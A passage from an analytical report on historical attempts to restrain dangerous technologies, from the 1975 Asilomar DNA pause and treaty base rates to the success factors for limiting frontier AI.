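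They missed a major discovery because they held back. In 1972 Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis found a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms. Mertz used it to combine the virus's DNA with bacterial DNA, then destroyed the result instead of putting it into bacteria. The next year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used the method to grow spliced genes in bacteria and later received the patents.

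Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973. Another participant remarked, "Now we can put together any DNAs we want to." Participants then agreed to warn the US National Academy of Sciences, though only a slim majority wanted to publish the warning (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). The academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

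### A pause that held

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They based their concern on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

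Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that the signatories kept their request narrow partly so that other scientists would accept it. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before joining animal genes to bacterial DNA, as Cohen and Boyer had just done with frog genes.

Such a request had almost no precedent. Time's *Doomsday* found nothing similar since 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany.

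As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. Nobody inspected them, but some institutions helped enforce the moratorium. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the listed experiments, and one company supplied the necessary enzymes only to buyers who agreed not to use them in those experiments. The British public was already nervous about laboratories because smallpox had escaped from one in London in 1973 and killed two people. That accident did not involve recombinant DNA, but it probably made the new danger easier to believe in.

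Some Europeans suspected the Americans' motives. The Zurich biologist Charles Weissmann said he had heard a colleague complain that the Americans had taken the first interesting results for themselves and were now trying to keep others out (Cassata and de Chadarevian 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*).

### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people came to Asilomar in February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, but the organisers also invited 16 journalists and four lawyers. Some of the scientists opposed any restrictions. Watson, who had changed his mind since signing the letter, objected that nobody could measure the risks.

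Berg later said the debate turned when someone suggested rating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner proposed using bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. On the last evening the law professor Roger Dworkin explained that courts might hold the scientists liable if their experiments hurt anyone, which frightened many of them. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one and approved the recommendations by a large majority.

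*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments roughly as shown in the table below. Each level adds to the precautions of the one above it.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
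| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
| Moderate | Putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making an organism that could seriously endanger staff or the public | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste |
| Too dangerous for now | Copying genes for toxins, or DNA from highly dangerous germs | Scientists should not do the experiment |

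The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. Its first full draft was so lenient that 48 biologists signed a letter of protest, and the drafting committee tightened it. The final version had four levels of physical containment and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

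A dense culture contains about a billion bacteria per millilitre. At that rate of survival, about ten bacteria would survive a one-millilitre spill, and about 100,000 would survive a ten-litre spill. This helps explain why the scientists at Asilomar also wanted to put off any experiment that used more than ten litres of culture to make a harmful product.

The formal pause lasted seven months, from the letter to the conference. According to Peterson, work in the United States resumed with the guidelines of mid-1976, which would mean that some experiments waited almost two years.

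### Why the rules became looser

The scientists at Asilomar expected to revise the rules as they learned more. In Europe, researchers tested one of the main fears using polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can give them tumours. They joined its DNA to bacterial DNA and measured how well the combinations infected mouse cells. None was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less infectious. In January 1978, virologists meeting at Ascot in England concluded that copying a virus's genes in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less. The NIH relaxed its guidelines that December and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

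Years without an accident could not alone have shown that recombinant DNA experiments were safe. If *n* experiments make nobody ill, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the chance of illness per experiment is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 safe experiments, the chance could still be as high as one in 1,000. That risk may be acceptable if the worst result is a sick laboratory worker, but not if it is a worldwide epidemic. The polyoma test was more informative because it checked whether the feared mechanism worked.

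Competition also pushed governments to relax the rules. By the end of 1977 France had approved an experiment with virus DNA that the United States allowed only in its most secure laboratories, and a European adviser pointed this out at an NIH hearing. Cassata and de Chadarevian found that European scientists had planned their experiments on the risks partly to get restrictions reduced. The evidence that the risks were low has held up well, and Imperiale and Casadevall call the original fears "greatly overstated". But governments would have faced the same competition if the evidence had shown greater risks.

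### How much Asilomar proves

Asilomar is a clear example of early restraint under the strict definition, because scientists stopped before recombinant DNA had hurt anyone. But it cannot show that such restraint prevents disasters. Grace concluded that the dangers were close to non-existent, so there was probably no disaster to prevent.

Grace also doubted whether the precautions would have been enough if the danger had been real. Suppose an organism would escape about once a month, and better procedures would halve that rate. The procedures would prevent half the harm if each escape gave people a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by only about a month.

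It is unclear whether the scientists would have given up a whole field that looked dangerous. They wanted to continue their experiments and avoid government regulation, and they tended to think their own work was safer than other people's. Pollack admitted that he would probably have rationalised away his worries if his own research had been at stake. However, the scientists did agree to postpone some experiments indefinitely.

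The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting left weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, a report on the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, Cobb (2025) notes that members of the 1975 Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret biological weapons programme. Rules for containing germs in a laboratory could not stop a government that intended to release them.

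Participants at the conference also said little about money. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. If they had known, Cobb argues, their attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a scheme to get rich. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) describes how people treat Asilomar as a model of scientists governing themselves, and argues that this has led to public distrust.

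Commercial pressure soon tested the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. Yet companies, which the guidelines did not bind, apparently followed them more carefully than most universities did. Grace attributes this to strong incentives to comply and more money for safety. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry grow. Firms could accept these rules much more easily than an indefinite halt because the rules let them keep working.

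### Gene editing and the babies of 2018

Moratoria like the one before Asilomar are rare. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts at least two, including the original, and several others that might qualify. The best-known attempt to repeat the original failed.

By 2015 a tool called CRISPR had made it practical to edit the genes of human embryos, and such changes can pass to later generations. In a March 2015 article in *Science*, Berg, David Baltimore and 16 others strongly discouraged any attempt to create babies this way while people discussed the consequences. That December the organisers of an international summit said such attempts would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. They did not call for a ban, and laboratory research on embryos continued.

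In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the next year. Several American scientists had known about his plans. Some tried to talk him out of them, but none alerted the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The number of people able to break the norm helps explain the failure. If each laboratory is 99 percent likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is 90 percent for ten laboratories but about one in 23,000 for 1,000 laboratories. Very few laboratories could splice genes in 1974, whereas CRISPR was cheap and had spread around the world.

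But the norm survived. In 2019 scientists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a formal moratorium, and in 2023 another summit declared that editing babies was still unacceptable. Cobb notes that it is illegal in most countries. Nobody has publicly confirmed the birth of another edited baby, though in 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos. The episode suggests that a rule can survive being broken, but it also shows that discouragement alone won't stop a determined scientist.

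### Paying for dangerous viruses

Governments can restrain research more directly if they pay for it. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a pause in such work that was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. That summer a government laboratory had potentially exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax, and officials had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Neither incident involved enhanced viruses, but both raised concerns about laboratory safety.

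The funding pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them resume. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of each proposal. The pause restrained scientists who needed federal money, but it did not bind foreign governments or private funders. It was also easy to reverse. President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025, to last until the government wrote a stricter policy.

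### Mirror bacteria

The most recent attempt at restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it found enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

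In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in *Science*. They recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria or fund the work unless strong evidence showed it to be safe. They did not ask chemists to stop making individual mirror molecules, which might become useful drugs. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

At the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, some participants signed a statement rejecting the idea that mirror life was inevitable. Scientists still disagree about which research to restrict. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would build mirror proteins, could help chemists make drugs, but it would also be a step toward a mirror cell.

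As of December 2026, nobody has announced making a mirror bacterium. The restraint is still voluntary and has not been tested much. In 2024 the scientists thought that making one would take at least ten years, though AI could shorten that time, and nobody had yet built a business on mirror bacteria. Cobb thinks this is the right time to act, because it is too late to do much once large financial interests are involved. However, the danger would be hard to study safely by trial and error, so researchers may never get the kind of reassurance that the polyoma experiments provided in the 1970s.

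### The pause that AI companies did not take

In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

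More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. A few employees of leading AI companies signed too, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

None of the leading developers announced a pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium. In April Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but this seems to have been the company's own schedule rather than a concession. In May Google said it was training Gemini, which it released that December and reported to be better than GPT-4 on most tests. Musk had set up his own AI company in the same month as the letter.

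This result has more to do with who made the request than with the size of the field. In 1974 the scientists best placed to do the experiments made the request, and they gave up their own work. Most people who signed the 2023 letter had no large training run to stop. Only a handful of companies could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 in early 2023, fewer than the number of parties in 1974, so the size of the field cannot explain the result.

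Biologists also had less to lose by stopping than AI companies did. A biologist who followed the 1974 pause still had a salary and plenty of other experiments to do. An AI company that stopped risked losing customers, staff and investors to its rivals. The NIH could withhold grants from researchers who ignored its guidelines, while AI companies depended on investors who mostly wanted them to move faster.

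The 2023 letter was also less precise. A biologist could tell from the 1974 list whether an experiment was on it, but AI companies had no agreed way to tell in advance whether a new model would be "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. This was probably a minor obstacle, since companies that wanted to pause could have agreed on a limit for the computing power used in training.

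There are too few cases to measure how much each difference mattered. Competition seems the best explanation for why the companies continued in 2023, because it gave them a strong reason to and no one with authority over all of them told them to stop. It explains much less about the gene-edited babies, where one scientist was enough to break the norm.

AI companies have been more willing to copy the containment levels of the 1970s than to copy the pause. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that requires stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous, with levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle germs. The policy lets the company keep working, as the recombinant DNA guidelines let scientists do. But the NIH wrote those guidelines for thousands of scientists and could cut off their funding, whereas Anthropic wrote its own policy and can change it.

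## How often restraint came first: a count

A base rate requires a list of cases that includes failures. Scharre and Lamberth's survey ends with such a list, a table of 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Each row gives the date, what the limit restricted, why people wanted it and whether it succeeded. The success labels below come from that table. It doesn't record whether the limit came before anyone had used the weapon, so the timings below are this report's own judgements, some of them debatable.

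### The 44 attempts

Scharre and Lamberth describe each outcome in a short phrase. The phrases fall into six groups.

| Outcome | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Seabed Treaty, blinding lasers |
| Mostly successful | 10 | Biological Weapons Convention, Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Some or mixed success | 3 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Short-lived, or collapsed later | 6 | Limits on navies, intermediate-range missiles |
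| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, gas shells |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows |

Leaving out the three unknown outcomes, 26 of 41 attempts (63 percent) were at least mostly successful. This success rate and Scharre and Lamberth's remark that arms control is the exception can both be true, because the table covers only weapons that somebody tried to limit, and most of the time states compete without trying to set limits.

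The labels are also fairly generous. The Biological Weapons Convention is labelled "generally successful, with some exceptions", though one of the exceptions was the largest germ weapons programme in history. Other labels have become outdated since 2022. The row on limits to nuclear arsenals is labelled "successful", but Russia suspended its participation in the last of those treaties, New START, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

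### Which limits came first

A limit counts as early here if nobody had yet used the weapon in war or, for a rule about a place, nobody had yet stationed the weapon there. Weapons already deployed in large numbers, such as intermediate-range missiles, do not qualify even if nobody had fired them in war.

On a first count, the table includes twelve early limits. Eight held, meaning that Scharre and Lamberth label them successful or close to it, and four failed or lapsed. Another four rows arguably count as early limits too. The table below lists all sixteen, with the main doubt about each.

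| Limit | Held? | Doubt about the timing or the case |
|---|---|---|
| **First pass** | | |
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Mostly | Russia had issued them since 1863, and a British version was in use for judging distances |
| Gas shells, 1899 | No | None |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | No | Austria sent bombs by balloon against Venice in 1849 |
| Submarines, 1899 | No | States never agreed to the ban, and a submarine had sunk a warship in 1864 |
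| Bombing undefended towns, 1907 | No | Overlaps with the balloon ban |
| Weapons in Antarctica, 1959 | Yes | Argentine troops had already fired weapons there |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Yes | None |
| Weapons on the Moon, 1967 | Yes | Same treaty as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Yes | None |
| Neutron bombs, 1970s | Yes | The United States later built some and stored them at home |
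| Fragments that X-rays cannot detect, 1980 | Yes | Germany laid glass mines in the Second World War |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | None |
| **Possible additions** | | |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1907 | No | The detailed rule dates from 1930, after the first such attacks |
| Nuclear-free zones, from 1967 | Yes | The Soviet Union had put warheads in Cuba in 1962 |
| Using the environment as a weapon, 1976 | Yes | The United States had seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to prolong the rains |
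| Anti-satellite weapons, 1970s and 1980s | Yes, so far | Both superpowers had tested them |

Two of these cases, neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons, have not come up before. Both involved restraint without a treaty. Neutron bombs are nuclear weapons designed to kill people with radiation while doing less damage to buildings. The United States planned to deploy them in Europe in the late 1970s but stopped after public protests. Both superpowers cancelled their anti-satellite programmes in the 1980s, although several countries have since destroyed their own satellites in tests.

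A first pass at the count can easily be inconsistent. It is hard to justify counting neutron bombs but leaving out anti-satellite weapons, since nobody has used either in war. Nuclear-free zones raise the same problem. If a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit counts as early because nobody had put any there, a ban covering countries that never had nuclear weapons looks early too.

There is a more basic objection to counting the treaties that ban nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed. Nuclear weapons killed people in 1945, and a bomb in orbit is still a nuclear weapon. If we date the harm from Hiroshima, the treaties came 22 and 26 years after it.

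In his Oxford University seminar, Renic also had a category for rules made after a weapon has been in wide use for a sustained period. Most of the other rows in the table belong there. Of the 26 limits that were at least mostly successful, only the eight from the first pass (31 percent) came before first use.

Early limits held about as often as later ones. Eight of the twelve early limits held (67 percent), compared with 18 of the 29 later ones whose outcome is known (62 percent). With so few cases, that difference isn't meaningful. The similar rates count against the idea that early limits are especially likely to fail because the people who write them have to guess how a weapon will develop.

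### From a count to a rate

Small samples easily produce extreme rates. If four limits out of four fail, the raw success rate is zero, but that doesn't mean a fifth is certain to fail. Laplace's rule of succession avoids such extreme estimates by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After *h* successes in *n* cases, it puts the chance that the next case succeeds at (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

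The rule comes from assuming that, before we see any cases, every success rate *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. We then weight each possible rate by how well it would have predicted the record, and take the average:

∫ *p* · *p*ʰ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ d*p* ÷ ∫ *p*ʰ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ d*p* = (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

For four failures in a row, this is 1/30 divided by 1/5, or 1/6. For the twelve early limits, it is 9/14, or about 64 percent. If the cases are independent and coded correctly, the same weights give a range that should contain the true rate with 90 percent probability.

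| Early limits counted | Held | Laplace estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve from the first pass | 8 of 12 | 64% | 43–83% |
| Adding the four possible cases | 11 of 16 | 67% | 48–83% |
| Dropping the five with some earlier use | 5 of 7 | 67% | 40–89% |
| Dropping the four limits on places | 4 of 8 | 50% | 25–75% |
| Merging rows from the same treaty or conference | 6 of 7 | 78% | 53–95% |

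The third row omits five cases: explosive bullets, balloons, submarines, Antarctica and undetectable fragments. Most doubts about timing don't matter much, because they affect successes and failures about equally. The four limits on where weapons can be put matter more, because all of them held and few people wanted to put weapons in those places anyway.

Some of the cases are related, so merging their rows changes the estimate. The bans on weapons in orbit and on the Moon are parts of one treaty, and counting them once lowers the estimate slightly, to 62 percent. But all four failures go back to the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907. If they count as one failure, and the bans on undetectable fragments and blinding lasers, which belong to the same convention, count as one success, the estimate rises to 78 percent. Merging the Hague rows is crude, though, because the 1899 conference also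 banned expanding bullets, and that ban held.

One treaty can also influence another. Scharre and Lamberth describe arms control as path-dependent because negotiators often build on earlier agreements. They think the 1997 landmine treaty probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible, and that Cold War agreements led to further agreements. Twelve cases that affect one another provide less information than twelve independent ones, so the true uncertainty is wider than the ranges in the table.

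### Judging usefulness with hindsight

If the sceptics are right, the limits that failed should be those on weapons worth having, and at first sight the count strongly supports them. Of the four limits that failed, one was on gas, one on submarines and two on bombing from the air. All of these became part of modern war, while none of the eight weapons in the successful cases did. Laplace's rule then gives an early limit a 17 percent chance of holding if the weapon is important and a 90 percent chance if it is unimportant.

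Like Royse's rule, this comparison is nearly circular, because states have little chance to find out how important a weapon is if they keep their promise not to use it.

Gas and balloons were not very effective. Scharre and Lamberth calculate that gas caused less than 1 percent of the deaths in the First World War, and they think it had little effect on the outcome. Germany's 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people and did little military damage. If we call these two weapons unimportant, only two important cases remain, both failures, but the estimate for important weapons rises to 25 percent.

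A fairer test is whether armed forces wanted the weapon when they faced the choice. Four of the twelve weapons meet that test. France was building submarines in 1899. France, Germany and Italy were investing in aircraft by 1907. The United States planned to deploy neutron bombs in the 1970s and was about to buy a blinding laser in 1995. In 1899, by contrast, no army had gas shells, and balloons were almost useless for bombing.

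| Weapons | Held | Laplace estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important in hindsight | 0 of 4 | 17% | 1–45% |
| Unimportant in hindsight | 8 of 8 | 90% | 72–99% |
| Wanted at the time | 2 of 4 | 50% | 19–81% |
| Not wanted at the time | 6 of 8 | 70% | 45–90% |

Most of the gap disappears. States still seem somewhat less likely to keep limits on weapons they want, but four cases are too few to show this with any confidence. Reclassifying even one case changes the result noticeably. Explosive bullets could also count as wanted, because Russia had already issued them to its army, and that would raise the estimate for wanted weapons to 57 percent.

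People deciding about a new technology can know only what governments want now, so the second pair of rates is more useful for forecasting. The first pair is still a warning, because the bans on gas shells and balloon bombing both failed later, and a forecaster who had judged them by governments' attitudes at The Hague would have been far too confident.

### How the stage of harm changes the count

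So far the count has treated first use as the deadline. The five famous cases show how much depends on that choice.

| Case | Before first harm? | Before large-scale harm? | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Yes | In most countries, but not in the Soviet Union |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear test bans | No | No, for fallout | Mostly |
| Montreal Protocol | No | Yes | Yes |
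| Asilomar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of the five came before first harm, and four came before large-scale harm. If we count nuclear war as the harm instead of fallout, all five came before it. The rate is therefore 40, 80 or 100 percent, depending on how we define harm.

Scharre and Lamberth's table already includes germ weapons, lasers and nuclear tests. Adding the Montreal Protocol and Asilomar makes 46 cases. In 13 of the 46 (28 percent), including Asilomar, restraint came before the technology first did harm, and in nine of those 13 it held.

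The looser deadline adds ten cases. One is the Montreal Protocol. In the other nine, states acted before the disaster they feared most, usually nuclear war. Those nine cover germ weapons, environmental warfare, anti-satellite weapons, missile defences, missile exports, intermediate-range missiles, nuclear-free zones, limits on nuclear arsenals and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That brings the total to 23 of 46 cases, or half. Restraint held in 16 of the 23, or in 15 if limits on nuclear arsenals now count as lapsed.

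Changing the deadline therefore raises the share of restraint that came early from 28 to 50 percent, but early restraint held about 70 percent of the time under either deadline. Optimists and sceptics about whether states act in time may disagree mostly about which deadline to use.

The looser count also makes the treaties look better than they are, because any agreement about a disaster that has not happened looks early, even if it did little to prevent it. Most of the nine added rows are counted partly because nobody has fought a nuclear war since 1945.

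### Attempts that never happened

All these rates cover only attempts at restraint. They don't measure how often people restrain dangerous technologies overall, because they leave out the weapons that nobody tried to limit.

Some failed attempts are missing as well. Scharre and Lamberth list 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss arms control, and they note that some of these talks produced no agreement. Yet only one of their 44 rows, the proposed ban on submarines, covers a proposal that states never accepted. They leave out the American plan of 1932 to abolish bombers and the failed talks on the size of armies. Adding these would lower the overall success rate.

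In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe avoided part of this problem by starting with technologies instead of agreements. They aimed to cover every kind of weapon and weapon-carrying vehicle that states had used since the Industrial Revolution. They drew on existing lists of military technologies and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, which gave them 24 classes of technology. These include machine guns, torpedoes, cyber weapons and hypersonic vehicles, none of which has its own row in Scharre and Lamberth's table.

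Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that are not weapons in themselves, such as electricity, railways, semiconductors and high-performance computers. They wrote that states had never agreed to limit any of these, or even seriously considered it. That is a little too strong, since Western countries jointly restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc. But those controls were meant to keep computers away from rivals, and did not require any participant to give up computers.

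The two researchers had good reason to leave these technologies out. States had little to gain from agreeing to limit railways or electricity, so the lack of an agreement is not a failure of restraint. AI belongs in the count if it is a dangerous technology that states have so far failed to limit, but if it is more like electricity, there may be little to restrain.

Restraint that left no record biases the count in the opposite direction, as Maas argues. Invented numbers can illustrate how much the two gaps could matter. Suppose there were 24 other dangerous weapons that states could have limited early but never tried to. The share of dangerous weapons under lasting early restraint would fall from 8 of 12 to 8 of 36, or 22 percent. If governments also quietly dropped another 24 weapons before anyone used them, the share would rise to 32 of 60, or 53 percent. Nobody knows either number, and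 each could easily be larger than the 12 we can see.

The missing attempts matter less for a forecast about AI than they might seem to, because people have already begun to propose limits, and the forecast concerns what happens after a proposal. But most rows in the table begin with a signed text, and the proposals for AI are at a much earlier stage. The 64 percent estimate describes agreements that states had almost all made already, so it is of little use in predicting whether they will make one.

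### What 224 studies of treaties found

A much larger body of research reaches a gloomier conclusion about treaties in general. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, used methods from medicine to combine statistical studies of treaties. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, wrote for Democracy Without Borders that it took ten years. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties.

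Only 82 of these studies were good enough, and reported enough detail, for the team to combine their results. Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, an interview with one of the researchers, gives the number of treaties analysed as 53. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, the team converted the results to a common statistical scale. They then compared six policy fields and several features of treaty design.

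Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. On average, they found no measurable benefit from treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems or the sea. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Systems for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also tended to do better, perhaps because each extra country wants the text weakened. Effects were larger when measured from a treaty's signing than from its later entry into force.

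The team had published a plan in advance, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which proposed comparing policy fields and types of enforcement. This makes it less likely that they went looking for striking comparisons afterwards. But as the title suggests, the team was originally interested in health, and the plan's examples of policy fields did not include security.

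These findings are weak evidence about early restraint on weapons. The team included only treaties among more than two countries, which left out the missile agreements between the superpowers. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some fields may show no effect because researchers have not studied them rigorously enough. An average can also hide a few treaties that worked very well. The Montreal Protocol is one example, although most environmental treaties have been ineffective, according to a comment in *Nature* described in Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

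Another problem is that countries choose which treaties to join. The synthesis linked the United Nations' convention on children's rights to an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them. Other treaties may attract mainly countries that would have behaved well anyway. Political scientists call this screening, as opposed to constraining what members do. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can do both, so evidence of screening does not prove that the treaty had no effect.

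The count of weapons also depends on the test for success. Scharre and Lamberth call a limit successful if states held back, while the studies in the synthesis test whether the treaty was the reason. The second test is much harder to pass, and sometimes impossible to apply. No country is known to have placed nuclear weapons on the seabed, whether or not it joined the Seabed Treaty. Scharre and Lamberth can therefore call the treaty a success, but a comparison of members with non-members would show no difference.

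## What the successes shared, and how far AI shares it

A count of past limits gives those on blinding lasers and city bombing equal weight, though one may be a much better guide to AI than the other. Forecasters can make a better estimate than the raw success rate if they know why some limits held and whether limits on AI would have the same advantages.

### Three lists of success factors

Watts named six factors that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate. Crootof named eight, but applied them only to bans. Scharre and Lamberth drew on both lists and asked whether states want a limit (its desirability) and whether they can make it work (its feasibility).

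| Subject | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Effectiveness | Military value; whether anything else can do the job | Military value |
| Harm | Whether army doctors can treat the wounds | Needless suffering; indiscriminate effects | Horribleness |
| Effect on the balance of power | Disruptiveness | – | Part of horribleness |
| Stage of development | Novelty; how widely armies use it | – | – |
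| Public attention | Notoriety | Campaigns and public opinion | – |
| Wording | – | A narrow, clear ban | Clarity; whether states are able to obey |
| Parties | – | How many join, and which | How many have to agree |
| Checking | – | – | Ability to verify |
| Retaliation | – | – | Fear of reprisal |
| History | – | Earlier rules | Earlier rules |

Usefulness is the most important factor in all three lists. Watts mostly describes the weapon itself, whereas Scharre and Lamberth also consider what happens after states sign an agreement.

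Six factors cover most of these: low value or a good substitute, a clear line, few parties whose cooperation is needed, visible compliance, fear of retaliation, and earlier rules to build on. The list omits horror at a weapon's effects, which has rarely been decisive. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet nearly all states have given up gas while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs. The list also omits public campaigns, which Crootof considered "far from decisive".

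### Testing the factors

None of the six factors is essential or enough by itself. For each one, at least one limit held without it and at least one failed despite having it.

| Factor | Limits that held without it | Limits that failed despite it |
|---|---|---|
| Low value or a good substitute | Battleships, 1922–1936; intermediate-range missiles, 1987–2019 | Gas shells; Soviet germ weapons |
| A clear line | Nuclear arsenals, from 1972 | Crossbows; submarine attacks on merchant ships |
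| Few necessary parties | Montreal Protocol | Gas shells; submarine attacks; city bombing |
| Visible compliance | Germ weapons, in most countries | Gas shells; submarine attacks; city bombing |
| Fear of retaliation | Asilomar pause; Montreal Protocol | City bombing |
| Earlier rules to build on | Explosive bullets; Asilomar pause | Submarine attacks; city bombing; Soviet germ weapons |

The submarine rule of 1930 had four of the six advantages. It was clear, only a few naval powers had to obey it, the world soon heard about any liner a submarine sank, and it built on much older rules about capturing merchant ships. It failed because submarines were too useful and Germany had little to fear from retaliation in kind. States gave up much less when they banned gas shells and germ weapons, but the gas declaration had a loophole and the germ weapons convention had no inspectors.

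Battleships and intermediate-range missiles are the most relevant cases for limiting a valuable technology. States wanted both weapons, but no more than five countries had to agree, and each could find out what the others were building. This suggests that countries can give up something valuable if there are few of them and they can watch one another. However, these are only two cases, and both limits eventually collapsed.

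Fear of retaliation can also make restraint fragile. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre give the example of the 1940 air war. Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities. In August, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. They also cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states and found that when one side broke a rule, the other nearly always did too. A limit that a party can break by accident is therefore especially risky.

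### Narrow limits and a halt to training

Proposals for restraining AI range from keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons to halting the training of the most capable new models. The six factors favour some of these proposals much more than others.

| Factor | Human control of nuclear launches | Limits on specific autonomous weapons | Halt to frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value or a good substitute | Yes | Rarely | No |
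| A clear line | Mostly | If it covers physical features | At first, but it would soon be out of date |
| Few necessary parties | Nine countries | No | Two at first, more later |
| Visible compliance | No | Partly | Partly, through chips and data centres |
| Fear of retaliation | Hardly needed | Yes, between equals | Only if others catch a cheat in time |
| Earlier rules to build on | A few | Several | Almost none |

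Human control of nuclear launches is the easiest limit to accept, because no leader has much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a rival could not observe how a country uses AI in its nuclear command. That matters less when countries have little reason to cheat. A harder problem is that a president might have only minutes to respond to a warning that AI produced, using options that AI selected. The president would still make the decision, but might have little real control over it.

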